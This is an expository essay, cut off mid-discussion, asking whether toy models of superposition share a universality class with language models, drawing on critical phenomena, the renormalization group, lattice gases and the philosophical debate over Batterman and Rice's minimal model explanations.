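# Minimal Model Explanation and Toy Models of Superposition: Do They Share a Universality Class with Language Models?

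## Superposition, phase changes and universality

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that stores more pieces of information than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained the best-known examples, some with only one or two internal dimensions, on artificial data. They did this because they suspected that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, store information in the same way. This is hard to check directly because nobody has an independent list of what a language model stores. Experimenters do have such a list for the toy model, because they write it themselves.

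Toy Models of Superposition studies networks with a handful of neurons, while language models have billions of weights. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself would carry over, but were much less certain about the geometric patterns they had found. Universality, an idea from physics, offers one possible reason to generalize. Physicists place very different systems in one universality class when they behave identically in certain respects. The philosophers of science Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have argued that a caricature can explain a real system when both belong to such a class. If the toy model and language models shared a class, the toy model's crudeness would not matter, at least for the behaviour that members of the class share.

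### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as that a text is in French or that a sentence mentions a particular famous person. Researchers have no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, whose coordinates are the numbers a layer computes for a given input. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If feature *i* has the value xᵢ and the direction Wᵢ, the layer holds the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all features. The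 number of dimensions in the activation space is the width, m.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network can give each of m features its own dimension, or it can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, so an active feature also shows up in the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. In spaces of many dimensions, the interference between each pair can be small, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

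Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on the sparsity and importance of the features. Sparsity is how rarely a feature is active. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King is nearly always off, because most words in most texts have nothing to do with him. The probability that a feature is on is denoted p. Importance is how heavily mistakes on a feature count toward the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

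Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a page. When the features are always active, the trained network keeps the two most important, at right angles to each other, and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two antipodal pairs, each with two arrows pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their arrows form a pentagon.

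The pentagon shows how sparsity helps. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. Suppose every arrow has length 1 and only one feature is active, with the value 1. Reading along each arrow then gives 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two far ones. Setting negative readings to zero removes the far ones without changing the active feature's reading. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading first also removes the neighbours, but reduces the active feature's reading to 0.69. Longer arrows can make up this loss for a feature at full strength, but less well for a weak one. The trained networks do something similar, with a slight subtraction and slightly longer arrows.

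If two features 144 degrees apart are active at once, the readout gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. The readout fails in this case, so superposition is useful only if such coincidences are rare. With five independent features that are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. If each is active 20% of the time, this rises to 26%.

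Because the outcome depends so much on the readout, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) include it in their definition of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind recovers each of them to a stated tolerance. In their example, two sparse features share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder that can set negative readings to zero recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.

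Before the toy model, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the word "superposition" for a pattern in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

### The toy model's equations

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature values, with n larger than m. The network compresses the list and then tries to restore it:

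h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and its *i*th column is the direction Wᵢ. Multiplying by W squeezes the n feature values into the m numbers of h. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, reads h along each feature's direction, as in the pentagon. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, usually a negative one when the network needs to cut off interference. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

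L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

that is, the squared error on each feature times its importance Iᵢ, summed over features and inputs. Elhage and colleagues generate the inputs at random. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. In most of their experiments all features have the same p.

The ReLU makes superposition possible in the toy models. Without it the model is linear, and a linear model never gains by storing more features than its m dimensions. At best it keeps the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would.

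These two lines leave out most of a language model. The toy model has no attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information from one word to another. It compresses once and reads out once, where a language model applies dozens of layers in turn. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), but the toy model only has to reproduce its input, so it stores features without using them. In the basic set-up, its features also occur independently of one another, whereas many features of real text occur together. Anyone appealing to universality would have to show that these omissions don't change the behaviour in question.

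### First-order and continuous transitions

As sparsity and importance vary, the best way of storing the features changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues called these shifts phase changes and mapped them in a phase diagram, borrowing both terms from physics. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system as some condition, such as temperature, varies smoothly. Physicists divide these transitions mainly into first-order and continuous ones, and the distinction is important for universality.

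A system held at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy. In a first-order transition, two states each have a free energy that varies smoothly with temperature, and the system switches from one state to the other where the two curves cross. The lowest free energy is continuous at that point but has a kink, while the state itself changes abruptly, as when water boils and its density drops sharply. Paul Ehrenfest, who introduced the classification, called a transition first-order if the first derivative of the free energy is discontinuous and second-order if the second derivative is. According to *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017), he was prompted by an anomaly in liquid helium at about 2.19 kelvin that involved no latent heat and no change in volume.

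The toy model has first-order changes in this sense, with the loss in place of the free energy. For example, five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. As one feature is made gradually rarer, the pentagon at first only deforms, with the other four vectors shifting towards the rare one. Past a certain rarity, it collapses into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector drops to zero. Elhage and colleagues tracked the loss of both arrangements and found that the two curves cross.

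Toy Models of Superposition uses "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change, not in the technical sense of a discontinuity that arises only as a system becomes infinitely large. A magnet needs infinitely many atoms for a true discontinuity because all its states contribute to its free energy at any temperature above absolute zero, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The toy model's best loss is the lowest of several curves, so it has a kink where the two lowest curves cross, however small the network is.

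When a magnet is heated, its magnetisation shrinks steadily to zero at a critical temperature T_c and stays at zero above it. The magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in, and the transition is called continuous because the order parameter doesn't jump. Just below T_c, the magnetisation is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where the power β is a critical exponent. When the distance to T_c halves, the magnetisation falls to 71% of its previous value if β = 1/2, but only to 92% if β = 1/8. Other exponents describe how other quantities, such as the specific heat, behave near T_c.

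A quantity that jumps does not approach zero by such a power law, so critical exponents in the ordinary sense belong to continuous transitions. The jumps that Elhage and colleagues found in very small networks therefore have no critical exponents to compare. Larger versions of the toy model may be different. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it with 10,000 features and report a continuous transition as the width grows. Their order parameter, the fraction of features that the network represents, climbs smoothly to 1 and stays there. They note that this transition too is strictly sharp only in a limit where the number of active features and the width are both large and the total number of features is far larger than either.

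### Liquids and magnets

A fluid also has a critical point, a temperature and pressure at which its liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. The order parameter is the difference between the fluid's density and the density at that point. This difference vanishes in the same way as the magnetisation of a crystal, though nothing about the fluid's molecules suggests that it should. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects measurements of liquid–vapour transitions, mixtures of two fluids, magnets whose spins align along one axis, and solutions of micelles (clusters of soap-like molecules). The exponents substantially agree, though not perfectly. Two of the liquid–vapour experiments gave β values of 0.324 and 0.341, which are further apart than the first one's stated error would allow. But both are far from the 1/2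 of mean-field theory, the older approach in which each atom responds only to the average of the others.

The simplest member of this class is the Ising model, a regular lattice in which each site has a spin of +1 or −1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. If +1 means "occupied by a molecule" and −1 means "empty", the same mathematics describes a gas whose molecules can sit only at lattice points. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, call this lattice gas a "crude approximation" of a real fluid, but note that the two have identical critical exponents, so studying the Ising model yields exact predictions for fluids near the critical point.

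In the late 1940s and the 1950s, many physicists thought the Ising model too unrealistic to describe magnets, since it restricts each spin to two orientations and each interaction to immediate neighbours. Their view changed as they learned which details affect the exponents. Cyril Domb's group at King's College London found that the exponents depend strongly on the dimension of the system and much less on the geometry of the lattice. A one-dimensional Ising chain has no magnetised phase at any temperature above absolute zero. In two dimensions β is exactly 1/8, and experiments on three-dimensional systems give about 1/3. The exponents also depend on the system's internal symmetries and the range of its interactions.

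The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed from ideas of Leo Kadanoff, explains why the list is so short. Near a continuous transition, fluctuations extend much farther than the spacing between atoms. The procedure averages over small blocks of the system, describes the result as a new system of the same kind, and repeats. Most microscopic details matter less with each round, while dimension, symmetry and range of interaction remain and determine the exponents. Kadanoff named this phenomenon universality in 1971. The case for the Ising class rests on measured agreement between unlike systems and an explanation of why their differences do not affect the exponents.

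Members of the class also have less in common than it may seem. The critical temperature is not universal, since it depends on how strongly the atoms of a given substance interact, and the Ising model cannot be used to calculate the boiling point of water. Even close to the critical point, members share only their leading behaviour. Magnets behave the same way when the magnetisation and the external field are both reversed. Fluids lack this symmetry, and Pelissetto and Vicari explain that they therefore show smaller corrections to this leading behaviour that magnets do not.

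### Universality in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use "universality" for a different idea. Olah and colleagues made it one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks. It holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their main example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, which they found in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw the same low-level features in networks trained on a different set of pictures. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same images without being the same feature, so correlated neurons in two networks are weak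 evidence on their own that the networks share a feature. Elhage and colleagues also use "universality" in this sense, in a list of observations about networks, and not in the sense that involves critical exponents.

Olah and colleagues hypothesize that different networks match in detail, down to particular features and the weights between them. Universality in physics is interesting because certain large-scale quantities agree even though the details differ. Two networks could learn entirely different features and still belong to one universality class, as carbon dioxide and a magnet do. Networks could also contain the same curve detectors but differ in how their loss or their storage of features changes with width. Finding a curve detector in every vision model is therefore no evidence that a toy model and a language model share a class.

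## How minimal models explain, according to Batterman and Rice

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that a highly simplified model explains a real system's behaviour because physicists can show why a whole class of systems, including the model, behaves alike on a large scale, and why the details that distinguish its members make no difference. For example, an Ising model has the same critical exponents as a fluid, although it contains no molecules and nothing in it flows. Most philosophers who write about scientific models would say that the model explains the fluid's behaviour by virtue of what the two have in common, but Batterman and Rice reject that answer.

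### Models that share features with their targets

Batterman and Rice oppose what they call the common-features account, which has several versions. David Kaplan and Carl Craver require the parts of an explanatory model to map onto parts of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Michael Strevens requires model and reality to share a set of "difference-makers", factors whose absence would have changed the outcome. Angela Potochnik lets scientists distort even difference-makers, provided that these lie outside the focus of the research. Rice (2020) points out in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* that all of these accounts tolerate false assumptions only where they don't distort the causes that explain the phenomenon.

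In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Michael Weisberg (2007) uses the name "minimalist" for models that are easily confused with Batterman and Rice's. He defines idealization as the deliberate distortion of a theory, which scientists do for different purposes. Some simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve the full one, and plan to restore the complications later. Others build several incompatible models of one phenomenon because no single model serves every purpose. Minimalists include only the core causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. For example, a box of molecules that never hit one another still obeys Boyle's law, which links a gas's pressure to its volume, because the pressure comes from impacts on the walls. The model is false about collisions between molecules, but minimalists think it explains the law because it is accurate about the impacts on the walls.

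Batterman and Rice's minimal models need not be accurate about any particular cause, but someone has to demonstrate that the model and its target are in the same universality class. For superposition, a minimalist would want to know whether scarce dimensions and sparse features cause it in language models too. Batterman and Rice would instead want a demonstration that attention, depth and next-token prediction make no difference to the behaviour in question.

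### A fluid made of arrows

The main example in *Minimal Model Explanations* is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau proposed an early version in the 1970s, and Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau published the hexagonal version in 1986. Kadanoff laid out its rules the same year in a magazine column, *On two levels*. The particles move on a lattice in which every site has six nearest neighbours. Each particle's momentum points towards one of those neighbours, and all the momenta have the same magnitude. Several particles can share a site.

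In each time step, every particle first moves one site in the direction of its arrow, and then the particles collide. If the arrows on a site add up to zero, all of them turn by 60 degrees. Otherwise they stay as they are. For example, if a particle moving right and a particle moving left arrive at the same site, their arrows cancel, so both turn, and one leaves towards the upper right and the other towards the lower left. Here, as in every collision, the rule conserves the number of particles and their total momentum.

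No individual particle behaves anything like a fluid. The fluid appears only when one runs thousands of particles for thousands of steps and averages their momenta over patches of the lattice, which gives each patch a flow velocity. Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti, in *A Poiseuille Viscometer for Lattice Gas Automata*, tested this on the flow through a channel with a uniform force pushing the fluid along. In a real fluid the speed is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the walls, and its profile across the channel is a parabola:

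u(y) = u_max (1 − y²/a²)

Here y is the distance from the middle and a is half the width of the channel. Halfway between the middle and the wall, the fluid moves at 75% of its top speed. The simulated profile agreed well with the parabola. Kadanoff and colleagues also calculated the gas's viscosity (its resistance to flow) from the simulated channel, and the result matched the value other researchers had obtained from how waves died away in the same kind of gas.

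The lattice gas shares its parabolic velocity profile with water, oil and air, but not its top speed. The top speed equals Fa²/2η, where F is the force per unit volume and η is the viscosity, so honey flows more slowly than water in the same channel under the same force. Similarly, Wolfram (1986) says in *Cellular automaton fluids 1* that changing the laws by which molecules interact can alter the viscosity but not the form of the large-scale equations.

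The agreement extends to less orderly flows, though the early evidence for this was weaker. Kadanoff printed a photograph of smoke swirling behind a cylinder in a wind tunnel, together with a lattice-gas simulation of roughly the same situation. The swirls look alike, but the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity, was about 300 in the wind tunnel and about 100 in the simulation. Kadanoff described the similarity as qualitative.

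### Three questions

The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, compared this crude gas to a square dance in which the caller tells the dancers when to step and when to turn. They said it behaves like a fluid only because every move respects three principles that real fluids also obey. Particles influence only their immediate neighbours (locality), collisions neither create nor destroy particles or momentum (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry).

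This is a common-features answer, and Batterman and Rice think that it stops too early. Someone who has learned that water and the lattice gas share locality, conservation and symmetry can still ask:

1. Why are these common features necessary for the behaviour?
2. Why are all the other details, which the model omits or misrepresents, irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

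The list of shared features answers none of the three questions. Nothing in it even rules out that the shape of the molecules matters too. In Batterman and Rice's view, the answers to these questions provide the explanation. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff come close to this view a few paragraphs later, when they write that the large-scale structure of a flow does not depend on a detailed description of the small-scale motion, and that scientists can exploit this kind of universality by designing the most convenient "minimal model".

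### The space of possible systems

Batterman and Rice base their account of how minimal models explain on the renormalization group, which can be pictured as acting on a space where every point is a possible system. One point is a lattice of spins that interact only with their nearest neighbours, another is the same lattice with a weak additional force between second neighbours, and a third is a fluid. Averaging over small blocks of a system and rescaling turns it into a new system, at another point in the space. Repeating this transformation traces a path from each starting point.

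A fixed point is a system that looks the same before and after the averaging, so it does not move. Many paths can end at one fixed point, and the set of all starting points whose paths end there is its basin of attraction. For Batterman and Rice, the systems in one basin form a universality class. They become indistinguishable after enough averaging, however different they were at the start.

Physicists also use these paths to sort the differences between systems. They call a difference irrelevant if it shrinks with each round of averaging, and relevant if it grows. A weak additional force between second neighbours in an Ising magnet shifts the critical temperature but is otherwise irrelevant. The distance from the critical temperature is relevant, because each round carries a magnet that is slightly too hot further from the fixed point. Experimenters therefore have to tune the temperature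 to see universal exponents.

Most details do not matter because their effects die away along the path. Changing the remaining features shows that they are necessary. If the spins of a three-dimensional magnet can point in any direction instead of only up or down, the path ends at a different fixed point, with different exponents. Batterman and Rice treat the fact that such different systems share these few features as a by-product of the demonstration, which strips away whatever is irrelevant and leaves the features that members of the class have in common. In their view, the fact that the systems share these features does not itself explain the behaviour. Marc Lange, Mark Povich and other philosophers reject parts of this account.

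### Adding two copies and dividing by √2

A small example from probability theory shows the whole procedure without any physics. Take a random quantity x with mean zero, draw two independent copies of it, add them, and divide by √2:

x′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

One then does the same with x′, and so on. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) singles out this operation because it contains, in their simplest form, the two essential ingredients of the renormalization group, which are representing a group of old variables by a new one and then rescaling it.

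To follow the distribution of x along its path, it helps to describe it by its cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third onwards. When one adds independent variables, their cumulants add too, and dividing a variable by some number c divides its n-th cumulant by cⁿ. Adding two copies therefore doubles each cumulant, and the rescaling divides it by (√2)ⁿ:

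κₙ′ = 2κₙ/(√2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n/2) κₙ

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, use this rule as an exact standard against which to judge small neural networks that they train to carry out the transformation. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies of the original variable and have the following effect:

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
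|---|---|---|
| First (mean) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Fifth | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

A coin toss that pays +1 or −1 and the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average are very different starting points. The coin has only two possible values, while the waiting time can be arbitrarily long. Both have variance 1, but the coin's third and fourth cumulants are 0 and −2, while those of the waiting time, with its mean subtracted, are 2 and 6. After ten steps, the coin's fourth cumulant is about −0.002, and the waiting time's third and fourth cumulants are about 0.06 and 0.006. Both distributions are then close to the same bell curve, and the differences between them continue to shrink with further steps.

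Each part of Batterman and Rice's picture has a counterpart here. The space consists of probability distributions, and the fixed points are the Gaussians with mean zero, one for each variance. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* makes explicit that a distribution can converge only to the Gaussian with the same variance, so the variance determines which fixed point it reaches. The higher cumulants are the irrelevant details, and *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls them "irrelevant" because they shrink as the transformation is repeated.

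Removing features also shows which ones are necessary. If the mean is not zero, it grows 32-fold in ten steps and the distribution drifts off to infinity, so we have to subtract the mean first. If the variance is infinite, the bell curve never appears. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so heavy that its variance is not finite. Adding two copies doubles its width, and dividing by √2 does not restore it. Dividing by 2 does, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point of that procedure instead. For coin tosses, dividing by 2 halves the variance at every step, and the distribution shrinks to a spike at zero.

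The averaging example also relies on independence. Near a critical point, the spins of a magnet are strongly correlated over long distances, and *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that one must then regroup and rescale the variables differently to obtain a well-defined limit, which can be non-Gaussian. The exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class come from a limit of this kind. Calculating them follows the same logic as the averaging example but is much harder.

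The arithmetic explains less about why such different quantities share the necessary features. It shows that a variable without them would not reach the bell curve by this route, so every variable that does has a finite variance. It does not explain why coin tosses have a finite variance, which is a fact about coins. Batterman and Rice's answer to their third question is therefore weaker than their answers to the other two, at least in this example.

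### How physicists linked the lattice gas to fluids

For the lattice gas, Wolfram used kinetic theory instead of the renormalization group. Kinetic theory follows the average number of particles moving in each direction at each place. Collisions quickly even out most irregularities in these numbers, but they conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. On scales much larger than the distance particles travel between collisions, only the slow movement of these two conserved quantities remains. The equations that describe it have the form of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion.

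The calculation also shows why a model needs symmetry, and how much. The way a flow carries momentum depends on a sum over the lattice directions, in which each term is the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between that direction and the flow. On a square lattice the sum is 2 for a flow along an axis and 1 for a flow along a diagonal, so the large-scale flow retains a preferred direction however coarsely one averages. On the hexagonal lattice the sum is 2.25 for every flow direction, so its six directions are enough to imitate a fluid that has no preferred direction.

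The Navier–Stokes equations can also be derived without mentioning atoms. *Discrete Fluids* (1987), by one of the model's inventors, describes this second derivation, which treats the fluid as continuous and requires it to conserve mass and momentum. It doesn't give the viscosity, which has to be measured. Because this derivation leaves out the molecules and still yields the same equations, it is good evidence that their form owes little to molecular detail.

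Neither argument proves the result for the lattice gas itself. In *Hydrodynamics of Stochastic Cellular Automata*, DeMasi, Esposito and colleagues (1989) proved that a modified lattice gas, in which neighbouring sites also exchange momentum at random, obeys the appropriate fluid equations in suitable limits. They describe the equations for the original, deterministic models as conjectured. Batterman and Rice's main example therefore rested at that point on a theorem about a closely related model, a physicist's derivation and a set of simulations. Together these make a strong case, but a different kind of case from the one for averaging coin tosses.

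### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice's second example comes from biology, where males and females are about equally common in many species that differ in almost everything else. Ronald Fisher explained this in 1930 with an argument that ignores nearly every fact about any particular animal. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If 40 males and 60 females produce 240 young, the average male has 6 and the average female has 4. Parents who produce more sons than their neighbours will then have more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to produce sons will spread until the advantage disappears. The same reasoning favours daughters when males outnumber females, so the ratio is stable only when the two are equally common.

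The argument assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice as much food as a daughter, parents give up two daughters for each son, and the ratio balances when a son yields twice as many grandchildren, which happens when there are two females for every male. In general, parents as a whole devote equal resources to the two sexes, and the 1:1 ratio is the special case in which a son and a daughter take the same amount.

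Biologists have separate results, each showing that some detail makes no difference to the sex ratio, rather than a transformation that averages over a population and flows to a fixed point. One such detail is the mating system. If one male in ten fathers all the young, a son has a one-in-ten chance of ten times the average success, so his expected number of offspring is unchanged and the ratio stays at 1:1. Other results show where the class ends. William Hamilton found in 1967 that the ratio shifts when brothers compete for mates. If n females lay their eggs in one place and the young mate there before the daughters leave, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two females, 45% for ten, and close to one half only when n is large.

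Batterman and Rice argue that results of this kind determine which systems belong to a universality class, as the renormalization group does for magnets. On their account, Fisher's model explains the sex ratio of a real species because both belong to the same class, even though the model leaves out genes, bodies and individual histories.

The two ways of delimiting a class differ in strength. Once a physicist has found a fixed point, a single calculation can sort all the small perturbations around it into those that grow and those that shrink, including ones nobody has observed. Separate robustness results cover only the details someone has thought to vary, often one at a time, so two changes that are harmless on their own could still matter in combination. Fisher's class has good support because biologists have tested it for decades and because exceptions such as Hamilton's have explanations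 that fit the original argument. A newer class with only a few such tests would deserve less confidence.

### Using a class without explaining it

Batterman and Rice argued in 2014 that a model's explanatory power depends on showing why the details are irrelevant. Rice later made a more modest claim. He distinguished explaining why a universality class exists from using the fact that it exists. On his view, scientists can use an idealized model to draw conclusions about a real system if both belong to the same class, even if no one can yet explain why the class exists.

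His example is the Eden growth model, which Murray Eden proposed in 1961 to study how groups of cells grow. It starts with one occupied site on a lattice and repeatedly fills a randomly chosen empty site next to an occupied one. Eden's cells are all identical, never move and never die, and he conceded that the resemblance to any complicated organism is slight. Researchers have nevertheless used such models for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of cities. The Eden model belongs to the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang class, named after the three physicists who wrote its growth equation in 1986. In this class, growth depends only on neighbouring sites, large valleys fill in quickly, and the rate of outward growth depends nonlinearly on the local slope of the surface. The noise that drives the growth has no long memory and no extreme outliers. According to Rice, researchers are still working out the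 details of the class.

Members of the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang class nevertheless share a measurable property. When the growing edge is one-dimensional, its roughness increases as the cube root of time. By contrast, if a flat surface grows by random deposits in columns that do not influence one another, its roughness increases as the square root of time, so doubling the time multiplies the roughness by √2, the same factor as in the averaging example. Over a thousandfold increase in time, the surface with independent columns becomes about 32 times rougher, while the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang edge becomes only 10 times rougher, provided it has not yet reached the limit set by the system's finite size.

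Rice does not claim that membership in a universality class is necessary or sufficient for explanation. It is not necessary because other links between a model and its target can justify using the model. It is not sufficient because the scientist still has to show how the behaviour would change if certain features of the system were different. Rice's separation of justifying a model from showing how the behaviour would change is reasonable, given the state of the mathematics. According to *E pluribus unum*, a short survey, researchers observe universality widely, but its rigorous foundation is not yet satisfactory in every case. Requiring that foundation before using a model would rule out many useful models.

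This lowers the burden of proof on someone who wants to learn about language models from a toy model, but doesn't remove it. Without an explanation of why the details don't matter, the case for a shared class has to rest on measured agreement in a specific quantity, such as the exponent with which roughness grows. The systems must also be different enough for the agreement to be surprising, and systems outside the class must differ on that quantity.

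## Objections to the account and the replies

### Which system explains which

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, sees a problem for Batterman and Rice in the symmetry of shared class membership. The Ising model and carbon dioxide belong to the same universality class, so if shared membership allows the model to explain the fluid, it should also allow the fluid to explain the model. Physicists do not explain the Ising model's behaviour by appealing to carbon dioxide, and Lange thinks that any account of how models explain should respect this asymmetry.

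McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern across many systems. The Ising model is one of the systems that show the pattern, so it neither explains the fluid nor needs the fluid to explain it. McKenna borrows a distinction from Batterman's earlier work between asking why one particular strut buckled and asking why struts in general buckle when the load reaches a critical value. The history of a particular strut is relevant only to the first question.

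McKenna's reading removes the asymmetry, but it implies that the caricature explains nothing by itself, whereas Batterman and Rice set out to say what makes a caricature explanatory. A physicist who calculates an exponent in the Ising model and applies it to carbon dioxide is drawing an inference. The inference also works in the other direction, since a careful measurement on a fluid is evidence about the model's exponent. Physicists usually start from the model because it is easier to calculate with. This is a plausible description of their practice, but it gives the model a smaller role than the phrase "minimal model explanation" suggests.

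### Common features under another name

Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice end up with the kind of account they reject. On their view, a fluid behaves as it does because it belongs to a certain class. But repeated averaging carries every member of the class to the same fixed point, and Lange points out that the model and the fluid have this feature in common.

McKenna grants that the shared fixed point can be called a common feature, but denies that this turns the view into a common-features account. On a common-features account, a model must be accurate about the relevant causes, and it explains because it is accurate about them. Batterman and Rice separate the question of what a model must represent accurately from the question of why it explains. The shared fixed point may help to answer the second question, but a modeller cannot learn from it which parts of the fluid to represent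 accurately.

The averaging example supports part of each position. Averages of coin tosses and averages of waiting times both approach the bell curve, but citing that shared property explains almost nothing without the arithmetic of the cumulants. Lange's chosen feature therefore explains little without the demonstration that Batterman and Rice ask for. But he could have chosen finite variance and independence instead, which both quantities have and which the arithmetic uses as premises. The disagreement is then about whether the explanation lies in the shared premises or in the proof that nothing else matters.

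Mark Povich sided with the common-features account in 2018. He argued that the renormalization group does not answer Batterman and Rice's three questions by itself, that a model can explain without answers to them, and that a common-features account is enough once it admits features that are not causes. The averaging example partly supports his first claim, since the arithmetic left the third question open.

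Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, considers a broadened view of this kind, though he attributes it to other philosophers. He accepts features that are not causes, but he objects to how common-features theorists expect to find the shared features. They would list what produces the pattern in each system and keep only what the lists share. Suppose one system shows the pattern because of features A and B, another because of C and D, and a third because of E and F. These lists share nothing, yet the features that mark the whole class might be G and H, which appear on none of them.

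One of his examples is a model of flocks and swarms that Vicsek and colleagues proposed in 1995. Points move across a plane at a constant speed. At each step, every point turns to the average direction of its neighbours within a fixed radius, plus a random error. When the points are crowded and the errors are small, they all end up moving the same way, and when the errors are large they move at random. Later researchers found that the model stays in the same class if each point follows a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are. The source of energy for the motion does not matter either. Bacteria and birds have very different motors and senses, so a list of the mechanisms they share would be short. Rice names three features that mark the class:

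- the units propel themselves and align with their neighbours;
- their number stays constant;
- the group settles on one direction although none was special beforehand.

This example works partly against Rice. Bacteria, birds and the points in the model all propel themselves and align with their neighbours, so a defender of common features can fairly say that they share these features under an abstract description. Rice replies that such features produce the pattern only in combination with each system's own machinery, and that listing them does not show why the machinery can vary so widely. This is a good reply if the aim is to explain why the pattern is so widespread, but it is irrelevant if the aim is only to explain why starlings flock.

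### Whether the three questions are optional

Lange asks why a model has to answer Batterman and Rice's three questions: why the shared features are necessary, why the other features are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the features they do. If a physicist explains a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry, a listener may want to know why the symmetry holds. Lange thinks the explanation is complete without an answer, because every explanation takes something for granted.

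McKenna replies with the example of the lattice gas. Its arrows produce the same flow past an obstacle as a real fluid, but this could be a mathematical coincidence, and someone who has only seen the resemblance cannot tell how far to trust it. That person may use the lattice gas to investigate, predict or calculate, but not yet to explain. McKenna credits the renormalization group with ruling out the coincidence. Wolfram relied on kinetic theory instead for this model, but McKenna's point holds for any argument that shows why the details don't matter.

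The reply applies to some of the three questions more than others. An engineer who wants to trust the lattice gas has to know that the shape of real molecules makes no difference to the form of the flow, but not why water molecules conserve momentum. Lange therefore seems right that a model can explain without an answer to why such different systems share their features, and McKenna seems right that it cannot explain without some reason to think the other details are irrelevant.

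### Whether renormalization explanations are causal

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice distinguish their kind of explanation from causal and mechanical ones, and many philosophers agree that renormalization group explanations are not causal. Sullivan (2019) argues in *Universality caused* that nobody has given a good reason to think they are not causal.

The clearest candidates for non-causal explanation come from arithmetic. A father cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, because 3 does not divide 23. No event brings this about, and it would be true under different laws of physics. But an explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. A physicist who uses Newton's laws to work out how one billiard ball moves another is describing a cause and its effect. Sullivan's test is whether the mathematics keeps a "causal tether", meaning that it still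 represents causal information about the physical system.

The renormalization group operates on a system's Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of every possible arrangement of the system's parts. A magnet's Hamiltonian includes the interactions between the spins and the effect of any external field. Philosophers on both sides of this dispute accept that the original Hamiltonian carries causal information, but they disagree about what happens to this information when physicists average over blocks of spins and write a new Hamiltonian for the blocks.

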